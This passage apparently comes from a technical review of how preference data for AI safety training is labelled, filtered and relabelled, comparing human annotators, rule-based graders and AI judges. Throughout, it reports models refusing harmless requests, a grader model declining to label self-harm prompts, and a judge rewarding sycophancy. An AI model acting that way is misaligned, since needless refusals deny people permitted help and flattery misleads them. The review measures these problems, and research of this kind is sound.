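| Different values | Answers the same way | Divide into stable groups | Measure the split more precisely |

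People can also read the question differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each will be consistent, but they will seem to disagree about values. Researchers can interview annotators to find out whether the question needs to be clearer. Bias that annotators share is hard to detect from labels alone, so researchers need an outside standard, such as a fact check.

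Few preference datasets allow these tests, because most items receive only one judgment. HH-RLHF's workers each wrote their own conversations, so there is no way to tell from a record whether a second person would have agreed. The larger BeaverTails release has about three safety judgments per answer, which is enough to find disputed answers but not to explain why people disagreed.

The cause of disagreement matters when a developer corrects for label noise. Suppose that 74 of 100 people prefer a detailed answer to a refusal. If 20% of the labels were flipped at random, the corrected loss rightly treats this as a 90% preference. But if the other 26 people chose the refusal because they thought the answer was dangerous, the same correction treats most of their labels as mistakes and trains the model as though only 10 people had objected.

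## Can written rules or AI models do the labelling?

Annotators often disagree because nobody has told them exactly what to look for. A developer can instead write down a standard first, then apply it using a language model, fixed rules or a few trained experts. People still have to write the standard and check how it is applied, and a mistake in it affects every label.

### A judge with a list of principles

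The best-known early example, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), replaced people's harmlessness labels with the preferences of a language model, which compared two responses using a written list of principles. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) cites a later comparison in which training on AI preferences worked about as well as training on human ones for summaries and for helpful and harmless dialogue.

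The principles were broad. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI object that an instruction such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the meaning of "harmful" up to the model. Vague guidelines give human annotators the same freedom. When they had people rank replies to users who mentioned self-harm, some annotators favoured replies with a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country.

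### Small questions and a weighted score

OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards split the judgment into small questions. A written policy first assigns each request a type of response: answer it, refuse briefly, or, for self-harm, decline with empathy. A grader, which is a language model, then estimates the probability that each of about 20 simple statements is true of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". The total reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

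$$R_{\text{total}}(x, y) = R_{\text{help}}(x, y) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x, y),$$

where $R_{\text{help}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness, each $\phi_i$ is a number from the grader, and $w_i$ is its weight. To find the weights, the researchers had a model write one ideal response and three flawed ones for each prompt. They then minimised

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(x, y_{\text{worse}}) - R_{\text{total}}(x, y_{\text{better}})\big),$$

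which is zero once the better response leads by at least 1.

Suppose a user asks for a stranger's home address. The helpfulness model scores a response giving the address at 2.0 and a short refusal at 0.5, so the loss is 2.5. The grader puts the probability of forbidden content at 0.95 for the address and 0.02 for the refusal. Multiplying these probabilities by a weight of −3 and adding the results to the scores gives −0.85 for the address and 0.44 for the refusal, and the loss falls to zero.

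The researchers labelled only 518 responses by hand, to tune the grader's instructions. The method needs a capable grader, though. Average accuracy on those responses was 94% for the largest of four models, 75% for the second largest and 44% for the smallest.

The table compares the resulting chatbot with one trained on human-labelled safety data and one trained on helpfulness data alone. Researchers rated the responses in the first two columns without knowing which model had written them. The last column covers unsafe prompts from real conversations, and its figures come from the grader's statements.

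| Safety training | Responses without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | No forbidden content, real unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Human-labelled data | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Mu and colleagues prefer the rules because they score best on an average that gives safety and usefulness equal weight. A developer who gives safety more weight might not, because the rule-trained model produced forbidden content in 4% of its responses to the real prompts, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human labels. When measured with two outside filters, the rule-trained model's rate was about four times as high.

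The human data also contained too few examples of bad refusals, a problem that rules avoid. The first model trained on the data refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with a refusal marked as a bad response, so the reward model's training set contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Safety data made up just 1% of that set. The researchers repaired the data by adding a stock refusal as a bad response to every harmless prompt, and the table shows the repaired version. Better-balanced human data might have closed more of the gap. Under the rules, any needless refusal that the chatbot produces during training lowers its reward, whether or not anyone collected an example of it.

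In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a much longer standard, Anthropic's public constitution on how its Claude models should behave. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the constitution into 329 separately graded items and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model graded responses on each item and also ranked whole responses under the constitution. The researchers then fitted weights that reproduced the rankings.

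The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the rankings from Gemma 3 12B produced a positive weight on it. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. So a judge can read a principle and still reward the opposite. Nobody would have seen this in an ordinary reward model, but here the researchers could replace the weight with a penalty. The trained models' ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

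Gaebler and colleagues also flipped some labels so that job recommendations matching gender stereotypes were preferred more often. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the chatbots trained with them, while reward models built from graded items passed on very little. The items can penalise treating men and women differently, but none records which gender a recommendation favours, so the weights could barely encode the stereotype. Using graded items is one of the few remedies for a bias that annotators share, although it fails if another item correlates with the bias.

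### Experts with a stated framework

People can also apply a written standard themselves. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that seven scholars built over about a year. Their framework draws on Islamic ethics, theology and law, but is not presented as representing what Muslims in general believe. Under this framework, for example, a response should separate broad scholarly consensus from minority views.

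The scholars wrote questions, read three models' responses to each, and marked every response great, acceptable or unacceptable. They kept a question only if at least one response was unacceptable. For each question they kept, they then wrote a better response, edited a model's response, or approved one unchanged. Pairing these responses with the unacceptable ones gave 5,386 preference pairs for 2,243 prompts.

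They left out a small number of items, without reporting how many, because reviewers couldn't agree on the preferred response or on whether it fitted the framework. These were mostly questions open to several plausible readings. (A further 303 prompts have no pairs for an unrelated reason: nobody had explicitly marked a response to them unacceptable.)

Agreement stayed low even with a written framework. To test the data, Sencar and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot with 4 billion parameters, and the three senior scholars who had developed the framework compared the versions' responses to 150 new prompts. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.142, so the written standard still left a great deal to individual judgment.

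All three favoured the models trained on the new data. With the curated responses added as examples to imitate, the chatbot won 51.3% of judgments against the original version and lost 14.4%, although those responses made up about a thousandth of its training examples. Its answers were also more than twice as long on average, which probably helped it win.

Adding the preference pairs did much less. The version trained on them won 28.0% of judgments against the version without them and lost 20.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The small effect may be partly due to how the pairs were built. An expert had written or edited the chosen response in 91% of them, while a model wrote every rejected response, so knowing who wrote a response is nearly enough to tell whether it was chosen. Wang and colleagues found that training on pairs like this worked badly for safety. Other possible reasons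 are that the new pairs made up less than 3% of the preference data and that the chatbot had already trained on many of the same chosen responses.

### Ten attributes and eight rules

An AI judge gives a verdict and perhaps a written reason, but doesn't record the smaller decisions that led to the verdict. Lyu and Rahmani's method, Symbolic Preference Labeling, stores those decisions. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, describes the prompt and the responses in fixed terms, and ordinary rules then determine the label from that description.

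The model assigns ten attributes. Six describe the prompt: its topic, whether it has an educational, historical or fictional framing, and whether it asks for a specific method or for step-by-step instructions. The other four record whether a response refuses, gives substantive information, includes caveats, and refers the user to help such as a crisis line.

Eight rules turn these attributes into one of five verdicts. In the table, a "sensitive" topic is one of eight, including self-harm, violence, privacy, and chemistry and biology. "Framed" means that at least one of the three framings is present, and "operational" means that the prompt asks for a method or for steps. (The numbering skips R4, which the researchers removed.)

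| Rule | Prompt | Response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Benign topic | Refuses | Unjustified refusal |
| R2 | Sensitive topic, framed, not operational | Refuses | Unjustified refusal |
| R3 | Sensitive topic, operational | Refuses | Justified refusal |
| R5 | Sensitive topic, operational | Informs without refusing | Harmful compliance |
| R6 | Benign topic | Informs without refusing | Helpful compliance |
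| R7 | Sensitive topic, framed, not operational | Informs without refusing | Helpful compliance |
| R8 | Any | Neither refuses nor informs | Partial compliance |
| R9 | Self-harm, except where R2 applies | Refuses and points to help | Justified refusal |

Each verdict has a fixed rank: helpful compliance (4), justified refusal (3), partial compliance (2), unjustified refusal (1) and harmful compliance (0). The higher-ranked response becomes the chosen one. If the ranks are equal, or if either response fits no rule, the pair gets no label.

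The first pair in Lyu and Rahmani's dataset shows the whole process. Its prompt gives a passage and asks for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by lawyers.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Discusses the contrast | Declines to analyse legal advertising |
| Prompt attributes | Benign topic, historical framing, no method or steps | The same |
| Refuses | No | Yes |
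| Gives substantive information | Yes | No |
| Includes caveats | No | Yes |
| Points to help | No | No |
| Rule | R6 | R1 |
| Verdict and rank | Helpful compliance, 4 | Unjustified refusal, 1 |

A is therefore chosen and B rejected. Someone who disagrees can object specifically to the topic, the classification of B as a refusal, or the ranking. The historical framing and the caveats made no difference here, and no rule ever uses the caveats.

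Both responses share one description of the prompt. This matters because an earlier version, in which the model read the prompt together with each response, produced different descriptions of the same prompt in 291 of 481 pairs.

Lyu and Rahmani used a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to confirm that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same response. They also listed all 5,120 possible combinations of attributes and found 476 that no rule covers. They recomputed all 465 labels in the final dataset from the stored attributes, without calling the model again.

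### Why a reproducible label can still be wrong

The bleach question shows a weakness in the rules. The model has to classify the question by subject, not danger, so its topic is chemistry and biology. Neither the chlorine warning nor "Yes, the two together clean better" is a refusal, and when a response doesn't refuse, the rules consider only whether it is informative. If the model marks both as informative, the warning and the dangerous answer get the same verdict whatever the model decides about the prompt, and the pair gets no label.

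The result is worse if the model classifies the user's message as a request for a method. Both replies then count as harmful compliance, while a flat "I can't help with that" counts as a justified refusal. The flat refusal would rank above the warning about chlorine gas, and recomputing the label would give the same result every time.

The attributes can also be wrong. Lyu and Rahmani compared the attributes a model assigned to 200 prompts with the votes of six people. Excluding unusable model output and tied votes, the model agreed with the human vote 100% of the time on fictional framing, 94% on requests for a method, 79% on topic and 76% on requests for steps. Most of the topic mismatches involved categories that the human raters didn't have. In all 43 errors on steps, the model labelled a prompt as asking for steps when the human vote did not.

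That last error has little effect on the labels. When Lyu and Rahmani switched the attribute off for the 109 labels where it was on, only two reversed. Most of the others stayed the same because the prompt also asked for a method. Changing a topic from sensitive to benign reversed 90 of 183 labels. Nobody has checked the four response attributes against human judgment.

The model failed to produce usable output for eight of the 200 prompts, all among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. It declined and urged the user to seek help instead of filling in the form. That could be a good reply to a person in crisis, but it left gaps in the data where safety labels matter most. Mu and colleagues used a grader without safety training for a similar reason, because it labelled forbidden content more precisely.

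A different model would also have produced somewhat different labels. With prompt attributes from GLM-4.5-Air, 409 of the 465 labels stayed the same, 46 reversed and 10 disappeared. With those from Mistral Large, 396 stayed the same, 40 reversed and 29 disappeared.

### What training on the labels did

Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma-4-12B-it with DPO on the 465 pairs, five times with different random seeds. They tested it on 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and on 655 toxic prompts. A control used the same pairs with labels from the earlier version, which were reversed for 65 pairs. They also compared the results with direct verdicts on each response from the same Llama model, using the 443 pairs where this was possible.

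| Labels | Pairs | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 45.19% | 86.11% |
| Rules, shared prompt description | 465 | 40.82% | 84.98% |
| Rules, earlier version (control) | 465 | 43.81% | 84.73% |
| Rules, shared prompt description | 443 | 40.47% | 85.01% |
| Llama as judge | 443 | 45.58% | 84.76% |

With the shared description, the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts was 2.99 percentage points lower than the control's (95% interval 1.82 to 4.15). The difference on toxic prompts was too small to detect. Reversing about one label in seven was enough to change the model's behaviour, though the experiment can't show which version of those labels was right. The gain is modest, since the model still refused two in five harmless prompts. The refusal counts come from a pattern search for phrases such as "I can't", so they don't show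 whether the other answers were useful or safe.

The judge's labels didn't reduce refusals at all, although they ranked a helpful answer above a refusal in 419 of the 443 pairs, compared with 357 for the rules' labels. Perhaps the model learned more from the rules' labels because they also included 84 pairs in which a refusal was correctly preferred, but nobody has tested this. The pairs were also selected for the rules, which puts the judge at a disadvantage.

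### AI judges compared with people

The judge in that experiment, Llama 3.3 70B, was also weak. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges with about 541,000 judgments. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 20th and agreed with the correct label 66% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, which selected the PiKacHHU pairs, reached 68%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 96%, so one judge's results are a poor guide to another's.

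**Cost.** In April 2026, the judges cost between $0.15 and $5 per million input tokens. Even at the highest price, a comparison of 1,000 tokens costs half a cent, or one cent if the comparison is run with the responses in both orders. The $8 million that Meta is estimated to have spent on human preferences for Llama 2 would buy 800 million comparisons at one cent each. People still have to write the standard and check the judge, which costs extra.

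**Agreement with people.** On a test of ordinary conversation, the judges matched human experts' choices 79% to 85% of the time, at least as often as people match each other in most preference datasets. Norman and colleagues argue that such percentages overstate the agreement, because Cohen's kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. With two equally common answers and no ties, 85% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.70. Kappa was probably lower partly because of ties, which the percentages leave out.

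**Consistency and position.** At the most predictable setting, a judge asked twice gives the same verdict more than 95% of the time, according to earlier work that Norman and colleagues cite. At a more random setting, this can fall to 70%. Consistency doesn't rule out bias, since a judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly consistent. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, combined very high consistency with a strong position bias. Qwen's choices were 19 points away from an even split between the two positions, compared with 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

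By the same measure, HelpSteer2-Preference's human annotators were about 3 points from an even split. Seven of the 21 judges were closer to even than that, and 14 were further away. With an AI judge, this bias is easy to remedy by asking twice with the responses swapped and dropping the pair if the answer changes.

**Safety.** AI judges are less dependable on safety, and their reliability varies with the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found them unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting open harm such as violence. Judges often disagreed about the same response, and the language and style of the text also affected their verdicts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) found that many judges did little better than guessing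 on responses that attacks had drawn out of a model.

*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that judges were good at telling refusals from harmful answers but overrated the harm in empty agreement, such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after it. Such a judge can supply a safety label but may rank two unsafe responses in the wrong order. BeaverTails' annotators also agreed less often when ranking responses than when labelling them for safety.

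### What the laboratories say about current practice

Anthropic now has its own model do some of the ranking. The company's January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data for future models, including example conversations, responses in line with its values, and "rankings of possible responses". The announcement doesn't mention human comparisons, but it covers only the constitution and not all of Anthropic's training data, so the company may still collect them.

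*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets a very different standard from Lyu and Rahmani's eight rules. It accepts that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but it generally favours cultivating judgment and keeps firm rules for cases where errors would have severe consequences. Askell and colleagues worry that training a model on a narrow rule can affect its behaviour more broadly. A model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the user. However, a ranking based on judgment is much harder to audit than one based on stored attributes.

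Lyu and Rahmani point to two later OpenAI methods, deliberative alignment (2024) and safe-completion training (2025), in which a language model again decides whether a response satisfies a written policy. Human comparisons still supplied the whole helpfulness score in the Rule-Based Rewards experiments. Mu and colleagues recommend using rules for whatever a developer can state precisely and human comparisons for qualities such as the coherence of an essay. In PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 suggested labels and people made the decision.

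## Does filtering or relabelling preference data produce better models?

Several teams have tried to improve existing sets of preference pairs by removing some pairs, reversing labels, adding new pairs or changing the mix of topics. Reward models trained on the changed data usually score higher on tests. Only a few experiments test whether a chatbot trained on the changed data is safer, and these provide stronger support for correcting labels than for removing pairs.

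### What a fair test needs

Suppose a team filters 100,000 pairs down to 10,000, trains a chatbot on each set, and finds the smaller set gives the safer chatbot. The filter may have picked better pairs, or the chatbot may be safer because a smaller set means fewer training steps, which keeps it closer to the model it started from. If that model was already cautious, any 10,000 pairs might have done as well. Training a third chatbot on 10,000 randomly chosen pairs would distinguish the two explanations, if all three chatbots share a starting model and training method.

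Reversing labels leaves the number of pairs unchanged, so it needs different controls from filtering. The team could reverse the same number of labels at random, or remove the suspect pairs instead of reversing their labels.

The results should cover over-refusal and general ability as well as harmful compliance, because a chatbot that refuses everything would score perfectly on harmful compliance alone. The AI judge that picked the preference pairs shouldn't also grade the chatbot, as one did for PiKacHHU. Few studies meet all these conditions, and most test only a reward model, which is cheaper to train than a chatbot.

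### Filtering down to a smaller set

The company Skywork AI made one of the best-known small datasets, described in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with about 378,000 pairs from seven public datasets. About 93% came from Magpie, a family of datasets in which language models wrote both the prompts and the responses. The researchers ranked the Magpie pairs by another reward model's scores, then kept the top 30% of the maths and coding pairs and the top 10% of the rest. They also filtered the safety pairs. The final dataset had about 82,000 pairs.

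They trained reward models on the full set, the filtered set, and an older mixture of 700,000 pairs that includes HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

| Training pairs | Llama 8B, overall | Llama 8B, safety | Gemma 27B, overall | Gemma 27B, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older mixture, 700,000 | 86.9% | 89.4% | 88.1% | 90.0% |
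| Skywork before filtering, 378,000 | 91.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Skywork after filtering, 82,000 | 92.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% | 92.0% |
| The same without overlapping prompts, 77,000 | 93.1% | 92.7% | 94.3% | 93.0% |

Most of the improvement came from choosing different sources. Replacing the older mixture with the unfiltered Skywork pairs added 4.9 points for Llama and 4.5 for Gemma, while filtering added only 0.7 and 1.2. Filtering lowered Llama's safety score by 0.9 points and barely changed Gemma's.

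Even the small overall gain may not be due to the filter. The comparison includes no run on a random sample of 82,000 pairs. Every run on Skywork's data also made two passes, so those on the full set processed more than four times as many examples as those on the filtered set.

The last row of the table shows that safety scores rose by 2.1 and 1.0 points when the researchers removed about 5,000 pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench's test prompts. This is surprising because such an overlap should inflate the scores. The researchers suspect that many of the removed pairs conflicted with the preferences RewardBench measures. They also introduced early stopping in these runs, so the removal may not be the only cause.

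The safety pairs came from WildGuardMix, a dataset with both refusals and compliant answers to the same prompts. The researchers marked the refusal as chosen for harmful prompts and the answer as chosen for harmless ones, so the pairs could teach a model to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. When they added all the adversarial pairs, whose prompts disguise the user's intent, the reward model's general ability fell by more than its safety improved. They then kept only the pairs that an earlier version of the model had judged correctly. Safety scores still rose, and the loss of general ability became negligible.

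### Tülu 3's mixture and a smaller rival

Tülu 3 is the Allen Institute for AI's open recipe for turning a base model into a chatbot. Its preference mixture has roughly 270,000 pairs, labelled by language models. Information-seeking questions make up 38% of the mixture, maths 17% and coding 12%.

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, compared this mixture with four other open datasets. They trained eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, keeping each model's training settings the same for every dataset. They then built a smaller dataset, UltraMix, from all five. The table shows average scores on 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, maths and code.

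| DPO training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| ORPO mixture | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, first version (170,000 pairs) | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, final version (190,000 pairs) | 56.0 | 62.1 |

Tülu 3's mixture scored highest of the five but is also much larger than some of the others. The ORPO mixture came within two points of it with about 40,000 pairs. The table ranks the datasets as released, so it doesn't show which has the best pairs.

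To build UltraMix, the researchers used a language model to rate each prompt's quality and difficulty, and a reward model to score both responses. In the four general datasets, the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. For the first version of UltraMix, the researchers kept pairs with a good prompt and a higher-scoring chosen response, then dropped those whose chosen response still had a low score.

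With this strict filter, the average score rose slightly for Llama and Qwen, but both models got worse at following instructions and writing code. Two of the other six models did worse overall than with the full Tülu 3 mixture. Djuhera and colleagues found that the filter had removed too many information-seeking and reasoning prompts, so they added some back, along with more maths and code. The final version beat the Tülu 3 mixture on all eight models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

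They also tested the filters separately. Keeping only pairs that the reward model agreed with did not beat the unfiltered Tülu 3 mixture. Neither did keeping only good prompts, or filtering by prompt quality and topic without the reward model. These null results are useful because many teams use just one such filter.

The 0.7-point gain in Llama's average from the last step is harder to interpret. Djuhera and colleagues describe the step as adding 3,000 pairs, but their figures for UltraMix's composition imply that it added nearly 12,000 pairs from Tülu 3 and removed almost 9,000 from UltraFeedback. The main comparison also uses the whole Tülu 3 mixture as its baseline, rather than a random sample of 190,000 pairs from it.

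None of the 14 tests measures harmful compliance or over-refusal. The researchers had a safety label for every pair but didn't use it in the recipe, because in earlier work safety labels had shown no significant link with performance after training. Tests of maths or general knowledge would be unlikely to show such a link. UltraMix is therefore evidence that careful filtering can improve general ability, but its effect on safety is unknown.

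### More pairs or better ones?

Skywork AI later tried to combine quality with scale. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources for *Skywork-Reward-V2* and kept 26 million. Fewer than 20 trained annotators checked a small part of the data. They used search engines and AI assistants but made the final decisions themselves. Language models prompted with similar human-checked examples then labelled further pairs.

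The researchers repeated this for eight rounds, each time looking for new pairs similar to those the current reward model had got wrong. People stopped labelling after about a million pairs. Two reward models, one trained only on human-checked pairs, then sorted the remaining millions of pairs with help from language models.

The table shows how different treatments of the same pairs affected the reward model's average score on several benchmarks during the first eight rounds.

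| Treatment of the pairs | Start | After round 1 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, rejected labels reversed and added back | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |
| Filtered by AI models alone | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Filtered by AI models alone, rejected labels reversed and added back | 70.5 | 71.0 | 74.5 |

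This is better evidence for filtering than the first Skywork experiment. The filtered sets were smaller than the unchanged one, but size can't explain the difference in scores, because adding unchanged data hardly affected the score. Later, another 12 million uncurated pairs did not raise the reward model's score above its starting point. A random subset would therefore probably have scored about the same as the full unchanged set.

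Human guidance accounted for most of the gain. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues varied the help that annotators received. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their filtering raised the score by 0.4 points, less than the 0.6-point difference that could arise from using different pairs. A quick second opinion from another person may therefore add little. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had AI-written notes on what a good response needed, and 3.2 points when they had search engines and AI assistants as well.

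Each human label took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. At the reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for nine months, the team would have produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels for about $8,000 to $82,000. This excludes the unpaid work of the researchers who helped and the cost of running the language models.

Liu and colleagues also give a sample budget of $50,000, which covers 50,000 human labels at 50 cents each and 500,000 AI labels at 5 cents each. The example includes several million further pairs at one cent each, but these would cost extra because the labels already use the full $50,000.

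The researchers also trained one reward model on each of about 40 open datasets, and another on all of them combined. The model trained on the combined data averaged 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 of the best single mixture. HelpSteer3, with about 40,000 human comparisons, scored 68.2, and three versions of Tülu 3's mixture scored between 68.1 and 68.7. Beyond a certain size, adding more existing data of this kind seems to help very little.

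A version of HH-RLHF's red-teaming data came last, at 44.8. The reward model trained on it matched real human preferences only 41.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The model may have learned to favour refusals regardless of the prompt, as did the small reward models trained only on harmlessness data in Tanwar and Atanasova's experiments. A mistake in converting the data could also explain such a low score.

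### New responses at the same size

New responses can help even when the number of pairs stays the same. Bai and colleagues trained two chatbots on equal-sized sets of HH-RLHF data, and workers preferred the one trained on a mixture of base, rejection-sampling and online data to the one trained on base data alone.

The later comparisons were harder to judge, so their labels were probably noisier, but training on them produced a better chatbot. A filter that kept only clear-cut pairs might have removed many of them.

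This experiment is fairer than most because it matches the size of the two datasets and uses human judges. However, it is mainly evidence about helpfulness, because nearly all of HH-RLHF's red-teaming data is base data.

### Reversing votes against refusals

Flipping a small number of labels can have a large effect if they all bias the model in the same direction. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find such labels without deciding beforehand what to look for.

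The method first turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then represents each difference using about four of 32 possible features. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of that feature, such as "refuses user's request". Finally, a statistical model estimates how each feature affects the chance that a response is preferred, with length held constant.

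In Chatbot Arena votes, refusing had the largest effect of any feature, lowering a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The researchers read pairs in which this feature was strong and found that the refusals were usually right, while the other response was often unsafe. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. Mixing the two datasets therefore gives a reward model contradictory training signals about refusals.

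Movva and colleagues then trained a small reward model on the Arena votes and tested it on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to RewardBench. On the safety questions, where guessing would score 25%, the model scored 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe responses. When they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature, the score rose to 46.2%. Scores on other subjects, including maths and instruction following, didn't change detectably.

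The comparison keeps the base model, training method and number of pairs the same, so it is good evidence that those labels caused much of the problem. Reversing 1,000 random labels would be very unlikely to have the same effect. Training a model without the 1,000 pairs would show whether the model learned anything from the new labels or whether removing the old ones was enough.

The corrected model still scored poorly on safety, while Liu and colleagues' best reward models score above 96% on the same questions. Arena voters also preferred sexual content. Removing every pair with an explicit refusal did not change this preference, so reversing refusal pairs can't be expected to correct it.

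The experiment also does not measure over-refusal. If some of the 1,000 refusals were unnecessary, reversing those labels would reward the model for refusing harmless requests. A reviewer could read all 1,000 pairs before reversing them, which would reduce this risk.

The same reversals also changed Arena's chatbot rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Correctly refusing dangerous requests can evidently lower a chatbot's score considerably.

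Skywork-Reward-V2 reports that automatically reversing rejected labels added 4 points to the score after eight rounds when people had guided the process, but only 0.3 when AI models worked alone. In the early rounds, reversing labels without human guidance slightly lowered the score.

Liu and colleagues then asked people to check a sample of reversed pairs. People agreed with 92% of the reversals made by the two reward models from the human-guided process, but with only 57% of those made by the 8-billion-parameter reward model from the first Skywork project. A team that reverses every label its reward model disagrees with could therefore introduce almost as many errors as it corrects.

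### Adding safety pairs to a mixture

Two of the open datasets in Skywork's comparison come from the same group, RLHFlow. Their names suggest that one has about 80,000 pairs, including safety data, and the other has about 78,000 without it. If that is the main difference, comparing them roughly tests the effect of adding safety pairs to a general mixture.

| Benchmark | Without safety data | With safety data |
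|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 79.2 | 84.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| RMB | 63.4 | 66.8 |
| RM-Bench | 64.4 | 73.5 |
| Human preferences | 65.8 | 66.2 |
| Objective correctness | 63.4 | 62.6 |
| JudgeBench | 65.7 | 63.6 |

Scores rose on the first three benchmarks, which all include safety questions, and fell slightly on the two tests of correctness. This fits the first Skywork team's observation that adversarial safety pairs could reduce general ability somewhat. But the table gives only overall scores, so it doesn't show whether the reward model got better at spotting harmful answers, at recognising unnecessary refusals, or both.

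The right share of safety data probably depends on what the pairs compare. WildGuardMix made up about 8% of the first Skywork set and included harmless prompts where the refusal was the rejected response. If all those pairs had used harmful prompts, they would have been more likely to cause over-refusal.

### Do higher reward-model scores mean safer chatbots?

Most of the gains described so far are in reward models' benchmark scores. A reward model can be good at ranking a benchmark's fixed responses and still train a poor chatbot, because during training the chatbot produces responses that the benchmark doesn't contain.

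*RewardBench 2* compares two reward models trained from the same Tülu 3 chatbot, with the same learning rate and one pass over the data. One was trained on Tülu 3's preference mixture, and the other on that mixture plus Skywork's pairs.

| Reward model's data | RewardBench 2 | Chatbot after reinforcement learning | Chatbot using best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 53.6 |
| Tülu 3 and Skywork | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |

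In best-of-N, the chatbot writes several responses and the reward model picks one, so the chatbot doesn't change. Adding Skywork's data raised the benchmark score by 7.9 points, but the chatbot's average on other tests rose by only 0.9 points after reinforcement learning and 0.2 points with best-of-N.

A reward model's benchmark score can be a less reliable guide to chatbot quality when the reward model and the chatbot are less alike. Some reward models that started from a different model than the chatbot, or that were trained on unfamiliar prompts, scored well on *RewardBench 2* and in best-of-N sampling but produced worse chatbots in reinforcement learning.

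Other comparisons differ on whether reward models with higher benchmark scores give better results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results after RLHF. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher scores on its own benchmark helped a chatbot choose better answers, but it tested this only on code and maths.

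A reward model's effect can depend on the chatbot it is used to train. Skywork's earlier 8-billion-parameter reward model scores 93.1% on RewardBench. When Liu and colleagues used it to train a Llama chatbot, the chatbot's average score on four conversation tests fell from 33.2 to 31.6, but a Qwen chatbot's average rose from 40.0 to 45.9. Skywork's newer reward model of the same size improved both chatbots, raising Llama's average to 40.9 and Qwen's to 52.3, so better preference data can lead to better conversation.

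None of these comparisons measures how often the trained chatbots comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. The safety score on RewardBench 2 also barely distinguishes good reward models from one another. The older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scores 96.9% and the newer 8-billion-parameter model scores 96.7%, even though the newer one is much better overall. A developer has to train the chatbot and test it to find out whether curation made it safer.

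### Which changes have made chatbots safer?

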